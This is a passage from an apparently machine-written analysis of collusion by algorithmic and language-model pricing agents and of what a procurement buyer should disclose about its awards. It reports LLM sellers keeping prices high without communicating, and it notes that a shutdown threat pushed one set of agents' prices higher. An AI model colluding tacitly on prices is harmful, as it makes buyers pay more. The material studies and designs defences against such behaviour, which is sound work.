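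### Hiding demand from every seller

Hiding demand from both programs can have the opposite effect. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) adds an intermediary that knows whether demand is strong or weak and decides what to tell two Q-learning sellers. At a price of p, buyers want 10 − p units in strong periods and 6 − p in weak ones.

In theory, patient sellers should prefer to know whether a period is strong or weak. They can then charge 5 in strong periods and 3 in weak ones, for an average joint profit of 17. If they don't know, the best they can do is charge 4 every time and earn 16. Not knowing should be more profitable only when the discount factor is below about 0.59, because it removes the temptation to undercut in strong periods.

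The programs did the reverse. Across 1,000 simulated markets for each setting, patient programs earned more when the intermediary told them nothing, and impatient ones earned more when it told them everything. The reversal also appeared with a different demand formula. As in Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory, sellers could earn more when the intermediary hid only some of the information than when it revealed all of it.

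One possible reason for the reversal is that a program that knows less about demand has less to learn. With 11 possible prices and a memory of one period, a program that knows nothing about demand has to learn what to do in 121 situations. If it knows both last period's demand and this period's, it has to learn what to do in 484. Real pricing software might not have this difficulty.

Wang and Ye warn that limits on sharing data could backfire. Their experiment supports this for demand data, but it did not test hiding bids, because both programs could always see past prices. The closest equivalent to demand data that a buyer could withhold is its forecast of how much work it will need.

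### High prices learned from profits alone

A program can also settle on a high price without seeing its rivals' prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales as if they had no competitors. In one example, each of two sellers sells a quantity equal to 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price, with random noise. The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximizes joint profit is 2.08.

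Suppose the two prices happen to rise and fall together. If a seller raised its price by 1 and its rival's price stayed the same, it would lose 1 unit of sales. Because the rival's price rises too, it loses only 0.6. The seller therefore estimates that it sells 2.5 − 0.6p units at price p, and the best price on that estimate is 2.08. This is the collusive price, and both sellers end up charging it because they have misjudged demand.

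The error disappears if the sellers independently keep trying enough random prices, although these experiments cost them some revenue. If they experiment less, the outcome depends largely on chance. Of three simulations with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. Sellers that included their rival's prices in their estimates reached the competitive price and earned more than sellers that ignored those prices.

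This seems to support publishing prices, but the model leaves out the main argument against it, which is that sellers can use a rival's price to decide whether to punish that rival. The model's sellers never do this, because they always choose the price that should earn the most in the next period.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found a similar effect in sealed-bid auctions, and their experiment did vary what bidders were told after each auction. Two Q-learning programs bid in steps of 0.05 for an object worth 1 to each, and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. Under competition, both should have bid 0.95. When they were told only whether they had won, their bids settled at an average of 0.24. The programs kept no record of past auctions, so they couldn't have been following a plan to retaliate.

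If the same programs were selling a service that cost them nothing to provide, and the buyer would pay at most 1, a bid of 0.24 would correspond to a price of 0.76. The competitive price would be 0.05.

To see why bids stay low, suppose both programs bid 0.3, so each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If one raises its bid to 0.4, it wins every time until the other follows, and then both earn only 0.3 on average. But the first program's table still contains its old estimate for a bid of 0.3, which is higher than what it now earns, so it tries 0.3 again. The other soon finds that it can bid less too, and both bids drift back down.

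When Banchio and Skrzypacz told both programs the lowest bid that would have won, this drift stopped and bids rose to about the competitive level. A program facing a rival at 0.4 could calculate that a bid of 0.3 would have earned nothing and correct its table without trying that bid. Google began giving advertisers the same information in 2019, when it moved some auctions to this format.

The equivalent for a procurement buyer would be to tell each loser the winning price and the winner the lowest losing price. Ockenfels and Selten's experiments with human bidders are a reason not to tell the winner the lowest losing price.

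I wouldn't rely on this result without knowing what software the bidders use. The benefit comes from the program updating its estimate for every possible bid after each auction, which not all programs do. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) also ties the low revenue in such auctions to particular Q-learning programs that are identical for every bidder. A program that stored past bids might instead use the extra information to punish its rival.

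Like the people in Dufwenberg and Gneezy's auctions, neither Wu and Zeevi's sellers nor these bidders are colluding in the strict sense.

### Talking and retaliating

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of communication between sellers separately from the effect of seeing market results. Five language-model sellers and five language-model buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90. All of them saw the results of each round. In half of the 20 sessions, sellers could also message one another.

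With messages, the sellers' asking prices stayed above 90 on average and moved closer together. Without messages, their average was not above 90 after the first ten rounds. So seeing past results was not enough for these five sellers to keep prices high.

The effect on what buyers paid is less clear. The average trade price was 90.5 with messages and 87.7 without, but with ten sessions of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. Sellers who could talk also earned less in total, presumably because they lost sales by charging higher prices. A note from the boss threatening to shut an agent down if its margins fell had a larger effect than the messages, raising the average price to 96.3.

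In other markets, language models have kept prices high without communicating. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four sellers set prices for 200 rounds, and each could see everyone's prices from the last 20 rounds. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 the monopoly profit, markets of four Claude agents reached 79, Gemini agents 72 and DeepSeek agents 24. GPT agents scored below zero because prices in most of their markets drifted above the monopoly price.

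Fear of retaliation probably did not hold these prices up. A seller that cut its price from 2.05, the monopoly level, to 1.50 while the others kept theirs unchanged would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents 18 per cent. Undercutting would often have gone unpunished, but the agents rarely changed their prices once prices had settled.

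The agents had reacted much more in the first 30 rounds, when they cut their prices after about half of new undercuts. Seeing one another's prices may therefore have mattered mainly while they were settling on a common price. Even then, agents built on the same model chose the same opening price before any of them had seen another's, with every Gemini agent starting at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00.

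Using different models gave no reliable protection. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 92, while markets with one agent of each kind reached 2. Lee used each company's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting. A more capable model might detect that it could undercut safely, but it might also be better at punishing a rival that undercut it.

### Can sellers compute who cheated?

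Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, argues that competition survives because catching a seller who cheats on a collusive agreement takes too much computation. P is the class of problems a computer can solve reasonably fast, and NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution fast. Most researchers believe some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

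In Maymin's model, sales depend on every firm's prices, a hidden state of demand and random noise. If demand depends on twenty factors that can each be high or low, it has over a million possible states. To decide whether a rival cheated, a firm must check whether any of these states could explain the prices and sales it sees if every firm had kept to the agreement. Maymin shows that the general version of this problem is at least as hard as any in NP, and concludes that firms with limited computing power can't police an agreement in a complicated market.

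More precise data reduce the number of possible explanations for what happened that firms must search through, making it easier to catch a cheat. More powerful AI would have a similar effect. Maymin predicts that rules requiring real-time price reports will raise prices.

However, the argument has a serious gap. The model assumes that every firm already sees every price, so "transparency" in the proof means less noise in the sales figures, not the publication of hidden prices. If prices are visible, firms can agree to charge the same price whatever the demand. They can then detect cheating without any computation, because any other price breaks the agreement.

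Maymin's proof that detection is hard uses this kind of agreement, in which all firms charge one fixed price. The difficult calculation arises only when every firm has charged that price, so nobody has cheated. Ye's most patient programs also learned to charge a constant price. In Wang and Ye's example, this simpler agreement costs the sellers only 1 of their 17 units of profit.

The model makes two other strong assumptions. First, the firms' agreement ties prices to a state of demand that none of them can observe. Second, the detection problem is hard in the particular market, so that no fast program does noticeably better than chance, which is a stronger requirement than P ≠ NP. Maymin argues that this holds for nearly all complicated markets, but accepts that simple rules such as matching the market leader may keep prices up in simpler markets.

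The weaker point, that better data and software make suspicious prices easier to interpret, is reasonable. It doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, and Stigler made much the same point about data in 1964. Maymin's theorem adds little reason to expect that publishing bids will help AI sellers collude.

### What a buyer's disclosure policy can reach

A buyer controls what sellers see of the bids it receives and the contracts it awards, but it can't hide sellers' public list prices or the prices they charge other customers. It also can't stop a seller from learning something from each win or loss.

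Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove a version of this last point. They call information valuable if it lets a player earn more than it could have by playing its single best action every time. In some games, a broad class of learning programs can't play without producing such information, even if each program sees only its own payoffs, including what its other actions would have earned. They conclude that a ban on all exchange of information between pricing programs would also rule out programs that compete properly. The proof uses games built for the purpose, so it doesn't show how much programs would learn in any particular market.

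A disclosure policy can close one channel of communication between sellers, though it can do little about sellers that talk to each other elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues mention that a seller could lower its asking price by a single cent to signal that it wants to cooperate, much as bidders did in the American spectrum auctions. If the buyer doesn't publish losing bids, other sellers see this signal only when the bid wins.

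Hiding prices won't help if AI sellers have learned from their own profits to charge high prices. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions, disclosing more information solved this problem. A buyer who keeps prices secret may prevent one program from monitoring another, but may also deprive both of the information that a lower price would have won.

How long sellers take to settle on prices depends on how often the buyer awards work. Pairs of DeepSeek agents that saw each other's prices took an average of 195 rounds to settle. That is almost four years of weekly contracts, but about two days for a buyer that puts a hundred small tasks a day out to bid. Lee's Claude agents settled within 10 to 15 rounds. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran a million auctions in each experiment, a number that is plausible for online advertising but not for office cleaning.

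A common objection is that simulations leave out uncertain demand, differing costs and new competitors, all of which make collusion harder. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) replies that real markets also have features that make collusion easier, such as stable groups of competitors and predictable seasons. That reply seems fair for a buyer that invites the same three firms every month, but less convincing for one whose jobs and bidders keep changing.

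The simulations also differ from procurement in how sellers win business. In most of the pricing experiments, a seller that charges slightly more than its rival still makes some sales, whereas a losing bidder in procurement gets nothing. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) is closer to real purchasing. Its sellers submit sealed offers to individual customers, who consider more than price. Everyone then learns the winner, its offer and its price, but not the losing bids. A losing seller can't tell how strongly the customer preferred the winning offer.

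That test uses the same disclosure rule throughout, so it can't show whether a different rule would change the bids. Neither can the auctions run by Fish and colleagues, in which language-model bidders always learned the lowest bid that would have won.

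## What should a buyer reveal about awards to competing AI providers?

An organization may buy AI services from a few companies, which have sales staff and other customers, under contracts that last for months or years. A person or firm may instead have AI agents bid for single tasks, perhaps hundreds of times a day. These bidders are programs, and the buyer may be able to test how they respond to different disclosure policies before choosing one.

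### How companies and governments pay for AI

AI companies mostly charge businesses by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, and post a list price for each model. In June 2026, a million output tokens cost $30 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and $12 from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026). Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, worked out that by April 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding-tool plans for large organizations charged the public list prices for tokens.

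Many large customers pay less than that. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that both companies give discounts, but that Anthropic takes a hard line once a customer has used up the tokens it bought. Replit, a coding platform, moved most of its AI spending from Anthropic to OpenAI in return for a discount of more than 30 per cent, according to 智东西's *曝OpenAI拿下超6.7亿年单！打“骨折”、送额度、配工程师，就为了抢Anthropic客户* (2026), a Chinese account of the same outlet's reporting. The contract is worth over $100 million a year. OpenAI's discounts reached 40 per cent, and when one bank was considering trying Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI offered to double the bank's ChatGPT accounts for the same annual fee.

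The US government publishes the prices it has agreed to. In August 2025 its central purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Anthropic's terms matched OpenAI's. About two weeks after the OpenAI deal, the GSA announced a price of $0.47 for Google's Gemini (GSA, 2025).

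Prices like these were a way for agencies to try the products. A new 27-month agreement with OpenAI, which GSA expected to begin in October 2026, takes 50 per cent off the price of tokens, with no minimum order. GSA's *Buy SI*, a public table updated in November 2026, also lists Anthropic at 40 per cent off until January 2029, Google still at $0.47 per agency, xAI at $0.42 and Perplexity at $0.25.

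### How far does the Danish lesson apply?

The private deals look a lot like those in the Danish concrete market before 1993. A few large sellers post list prices, then give big customers discounts that nobody else can see. Danish discounts averaged 25 to 31 per cent, and the AI discounts reporters have learned of are slightly larger. If an authority published every large customer's price, Anthropic would know what it had to match, and OpenAI's other customers would ask for Replit's terms.

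The prices in the government's table are more like those posted at a petrol station. Any eligible agency can buy at the listed price, so a low price can attract more users, and Google undercut the price that OpenAI had already published. However, the sellers were accepting low prices to establish themselves in government, so this is weak evidence of what they will do once they want to make a profit.

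Rivals can easily work out transaction prices from the table. At June's list prices, 50 per cent off GPT-5.5 and 40 per cent off Claude Opus 4.8 both come to $15 per million output tokens. That may well be a coincidence, but either company could discover it from published figures. The offers from Google, xAI and Perplexity all end in February or March 2027, so those three will set new prices at about the same time, when they can all see everyone's current terms. Staggered end dates and sealed offers would give them less to coordinate on.

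AI services differ from concrete most in the product itself, which is far less uniform. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compares companies that run the same AI model and finds that they differ substantially in accuracy, speed and price. Price was almost unrelated to accuracy, though more expensive providers were usually faster. Tokens aren't a fixed unit either. Willison estimates that one new Claude model cost about 1.4 times as much as its predecessor, after accounting for its different way of dividing text into tokens. A rival that sees a low price per token therefore can't be sure that it was undercut on the finished job.

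AI prices also go out of date faster. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the price of cheaper models halves every 1.1 years, or falls about 15 per cent in three months. A figure published with the Danish delay would be wrong by about that much, enough to hide a moderate discount. Prices of the most advanced models show no such steady fall, so old figures for them could still be useful to rivals.

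The same study finds that the market has become less concentrated. Its concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, roughly the difference between a market with two equal sellers and one with five. Five sellers are still few enough to collude. But *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports frequent changes among the leading models, and Demirer and colleagues find that models anyone can download and run cost about 90 per cent less than comparable closed ones. Both could make it harder for companies to keep prices high.

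Publication helps buyers only if a lower price wins customers, and the evidence on that conflicts. *State of AI* (2026) finds that a 10 per cent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, while Demirer and colleagues' early estimate is a little over 10 per cent more use. The lower figure comes from comparing different models, and the more expensive ones are often better, so it probably understates how much buyers care about price. Some large customers can switch providers. Replit needed a few hours to change its code. At Rippling, a software company, Anthropic's share of several hundred engineers' AI coding work fell from 57 to 18 per cent between May and October 2026, while OpenAI's rose from 16 to 52 per cent.

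None of this suggests that AI companies are colluding now. Their private discounts look more like competition, and a private buyer has good reason to keep its discount confidential so that sellers can keep offering discounts.

### Agents that bid for single tasks

Some systems hold "auctions" in which software calculates the bids. In *Agora* (2026), each agent's bid is based on its estimated chance of doing the task correctly and the money and time it would use. Agents that don't choose their prices can't collude by raising them, so the owner of such a system can record and publish whatever is useful.

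Bids are real prices when different firms own the agents. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, design a platform for buyers with many similar tasks, such as coding jobs that automated tests can mark. It works as follows:

1. Every provider submits a bid before seeing the next task.
2. The platform rules out providers whose scores so far are clearly below the buyer's standard.
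3. The lowest remaining bidder gets the task, with some allowance for providers that the platform knows little about.
4. The winner receives roughly the second-lowest bid instead of its own, and the platform scores its work.

A provider's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid, so its best bid is the amount it expects the task to cost. It can estimate that from its own past costs alone. The platform can therefore withhold all information about rivals without making it harder for providers to bid sensibly.

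But once the platform has plenty of scores, the winner can work out the runner-up's bid from the payment it receives.

This payment rule also makes one kind of collusion very stable. Suppose two providers' costs are 1 cent and 4 cents. If both bid honestly, the cheaper one wins and receives 4. If the more expensive one bids 7 instead, the buyer pays 7. The more expensive provider has no reason to break the arrangement, because it could win only by bidding below 1, and would then receive 1 for work that costs it 4. It would presumably want a favour in return on tasks where it is cheaper. The providers don't need to monitor each other, so keeping awards secret can't prevent this collusion. Rontogiannis and colleagues study providers that each bid from their own records, so their results don't cover it. A buyer that suspects collusion may do better to pay winners what they bid.

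### What to disclose, item by item

The advice in the table is for a buyer that is free to choose what to reveal. Public buyers also have to follow procurement law. The last column shows which evidence comes from human markets and which comes from tests on AI.

| Item | What it tells rivals | What it does for the buyer | Who should see it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation criteria | What the buyer values, but nobody's price | Attracts more suitable offers | Everyone, before bidding; keep the test questions secret | Human purchasing |
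| Number of bidders | How hard they have to compete | A high number may lower bids; a low one may raise them | Nobody until the award, then a yearly average | Human purchasing |
| Winner's identity | Whom to copy or punish | Lets outsiders check for favouritism | Everyone if the buyer is public; otherwise only the winner | Human auctions |
| Winning price | Whether somebody undercut | Shows losers and newcomers what to beat | Everyone, as a rounded yearly average; perhaps losing agents at once | Human markets; AI tests that partly disagree |
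| Losing bids | Who kept to an agreement, and how much more the winner could have charged | Helps to detect collusion | An auditor | Human auctions; theory |
| Quality scores | Rivals' strengths and sometimes their prices | Helps providers improve | Each bidder, for its own work only | AI platform design, not tested against collusion |
| Volumes | How much an undercut could gain, and who is losing business | Lets providers plan capacity | All bidders get a rough forecast; an auditor gets each provider's share | Human experiments on sales; mixed AI tests on demand |
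| Reasons for the decision | Why a rival's offer was better | Improves later offers and prevents disputes | The bidder concerned, about its own offer | Human purchasing |

The winning price is the hardest item to decide on. Hiding it makes an undercut harder for rivals to detect, but some simple learning programs bid competitively only when they were told what price would have won. A buyer with hundreds of tasks a day could test which effect is larger. It could randomly split the agents into separate groups, tell the losers in one group the price they had to beat, and compare what it pays in each group after a few weeks. An organization that signs one contract a year can't run this test, so it has to rely mostly on evidence from human markets.

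Hiding losing bids from the winner may also keep prices lower. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, where losing offers stay hidden, even the most profitable agent earned less than a third of what it could have made had it known the customers' preferences and the best rival offer. Part of the shortfall came from winning at unnecessarily low prices. Giving one model more time to think made it lose fewer customers but underprice by more when it won. Customers would probably have paid more if the winner had seen the other offers.

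Sometimes the seller asks the buyer for information about its awards. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Is Offering 30% Discounts to Win Bigger AI Budgets*, reports that Anthropic ties its largest discounts to proof that a set share of the customer's AI budget goes to Anthropic. If a customer proves that the share is 60 per cent, Anthropic learns that its rivals together have 40 per cent. If the customer gives two sellers such proof every quarter, each can follow the other's sales quite closely. A discount of more than 30 per cent may still justify the disclosure. The customer could have an accountant confirm that the share is above the threshold without giving the exact figure or naming the other sellers.

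### A monthly task and four providers

Suppose a buyer awards the same task every month and will pay at most $100,000 for it, and four companies can each do it for $60,000. The task should cost the buyer about $720,000 a year if the companies compete, and $1.2 million if they all collude at the maximum price. When they collude, each company makes a $40,000 profit in the months it wins, or $10,000 a month on average, which it stands to lose if the others start competing.

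| Policy | What the providers see | How they can collude | Gain from one undercut | Future collusion needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Every name and bid, the same day | All bid $100,000 and the buyer draws lots | About $30,000 | 3 months |
| Partial | The winner's name and price, the same day | All bid $100,000 and the buyer draws lots | About $30,000 | 3 months |
| Closed | Only whether they won | They take turns | About $40,000 | 4 months |

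Under the open and partial policies, a provider that bids slightly below $100,000 is sure to earn $40,000 instead of an average of $10,000, but everyone sees the lower price. Under the closed policy, the providers have to take turns, because a provider that loses a draw can't tell whether it was undercut or unlucky. Even with honest draws, a provider has a 10 per cent chance of losing eight months in a row. Taking turns makes undercutting more tempting, because a provider waiting for its turn earns nothing that month, but the provider whose turn it was will notice.

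The closed policy therefore raises the amount of future business needed to sustain collusion from three months to four. The difference would hardly matter to concrete producers who expect to share a town for decades. It could matter to an AI company that expects a rival's new model to take all the work in three and a half months. That company would go on colluding under the first two policies but undercut under the closed one. A company that expects to stay in the market for a year would collude under all three.

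The open and partial policies look equally bad in the table, but the open policy is worse if the providers have a mediator, such as shared software, that can use the losing bids.

Secrecy can also keep out newcomers, such as a fifth company that could do the task for $50,000. The buyer could attract it by publishing the average price once a year, rounded to the nearest $1,000. Colluding providers would learn very little, because one of them could bid $99,700 every month and the average would still round to $100,000. In this example, the best policy is probably the closed one plus a rounded yearly average. That conclusion comes from the theory of human cartels, and nobody seems to have tried the combination on AI providers.

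### When the result gets out anyway

Winning companies like to name their customers, and the press soon learned the approximate size of Replit's discount. A winner has less reason to publish its exact price, since its other customers would ask for the same price. A buyer can add a contract clause that forbids the winner to share the price with competitors. Firms that are already colluding may ignore the clause, but they will find it harder to explain why they shared the price.

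If the lowest bid always wins, each loser knows that the winning bid was no higher than its own. Agents that bid often can learn much more by experimenting. Suppose a rival always bids the same whole number of dollars between 60 and 100. An agent that halves the range with each bid can find the number in about six tasks, which might take an hour. Hiding the winning price would achieve little when a rival is that predictable. However, some of the test bids win, so the buyer pays less during the search. The search takes longer if the buyer considers quality as well as price, or invites different agents each time.

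### Can copies of one model predict each other?

Two agents built on the same model might make similar bids without seeing any results. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models questions with many valid answers, such as naming a city. When rewarded for giving the same answer, two copies of a model matched 72 per cent of the time and two people matched 31 per cent of the time. When rewarded for giving different answers, copies still matched 27 per cent of the time and people 4 per cent. Different models matched less often than copies of the same model did.

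If this carries over to prices, copies should be better at submitting identical bids than at taking turns, which requires one of them to bid low while the others bid high. In the monthly example, identical bids help a cartel only if the winning price is public. Hiding that price might therefore work better against copies than against people. The buyer could also award every tie to the provider with the best quality score instead of drawing lots, so that the others gain nothing by bidding the same. Both ideas are inferences, and naming cities is very different from pricing a contract.

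Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, tested actual bids by having 20 models, each under three different sets of instructions, bid in sealed auctions. They then removed the part of each bid that the visible facts about the order could explain. The remainders had a correlation of 0.053 between two agents using the same model, and practically none between agents using different models. The same-model link is real on average but very weak, since one agent's unexplained bid accounts for only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in the other's. For one of the 19 developers, the link was negative.

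That result doesn't show how well a provider could predict a rival's bid by running its own copy of the model. The test deliberately removed the part of the bid that depends on visible facts, and the copy could reproduce that part too. We found no experiment that directly measures how accurate such predictions would be.

Bids that move together can cost the buyer money even if nobody intends it. Suppose two agents each bid 70 half the time and 90 the other half. If they choose independently, at least one bids 70 in three auctions out of four, and the average winning price is 75. If they always bid the same amount, the average is 80, even though each agent still bids 70 half the time.

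A buyer could invite different models as a precaution, but in the markets Lee ran, only a mix of four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Keppo and colleagues found that differences between agents generally weakened collusion, but differences in model size alone did not.

Variety among models can also leave the best agent with too little competition. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) finds that, in sealed-bid markets for language-model tasks, winners with diverse competing models held back 19.8 per cent of what they could have offered, compared with 12.3 per cent when the models were similar. With one strong general model and three weak or specialized ones, the winner held back 29.1 per cent, and the market lost 5.1 per cent of the total value because tasks went to the wrong agent. Replacing one of the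 three with a second strong general model cut that loss to 0.8 per cent. A buyer should therefore look for at least two strong providers that use different models before adding weaker ones for variety.

The buyer also needs to know who is behind each bid. Xu and colleagues examined a day of auctions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, where 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators. The market was about as concentrated as one with 15 equal bidders when counted by identity, but closer to one with four when counted by operator. Those bidders weren't language models, but an AI firm could also enter several agents under different names. The buyer can ask each bidder to name its operator and underlying model, and pass the answers to an auditor.

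### What an auditor needs to see

A bid history shows what a pricing program did, but not what it would have done if a rival had charged less. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose that an auditor test a frozen copy of each program. The auditor enters every possible combination of recent prices, records what each program would charge next, and follows the sequence until prices settle.

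Competing programs usually return to their normal prices immediately, whatever the starting point. Colluding programs tend to go through a period of low prices first, as punishment for undercutting, and many different starting points lead to the same punishment. In 1,800 pairs of simulated Q-learning programs, a measure of this convergence had a correlation of 0.67 with how collusive their profits were. To measure it, an auditor doesn't need the source code, the training data or an estimate of the competitive price.

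The method can miss programs that never return to the high price after a rival undercuts them. A bottleneck also isn't proof of collusion, and the auditor has to verify that the frozen copy is the program the seller uses. The number of questions grows quickly. Two sellers with 15 possible prices and a memory of one round require 225 questions, four sellers require 50,625, and four sellers with a memory of two rounds require over 2.5 billion. An auditor could test only a sample for an agent that also reads messages and keeps notes. The auditor might replay real auctions with one rival's bid lowered and see how the agent's next bids change, but Eschenbaum and Meylahn did not test this extension of the idea.

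*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) uses a statistical test of whether a seller could have earned more by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. If so, the seller may have been holding back from competition. But a seller can pass the test by overstating its costs. A price of $100,000 looks reasonable if the seller says the work costs $90,000, but much less reasonable if the work costs $60,000. The auditor therefore needs cost records, such as the computing time each task used. It also needs every bidder's records for the same tasks, because Xu and colleagues show that checking one bidder at a time can miss bids that move together.

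A buyer that runs its own marketplace for agents could make this access a condition of bidding. Each provider would deposit a frozen copy of its agent after every change and keep a log of the model version, settings, the information the agent received before each bid and any messages it exchanged with other agents. An organization negotiating with a company's sales staff usually has no program to query, so its auditor would have to rely on offers, contracts and invoices.

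The log should also include the agents' instructions, since these can matter more than what the agents see. When Keppo and colleagues told their agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, prices fell almost to cost.
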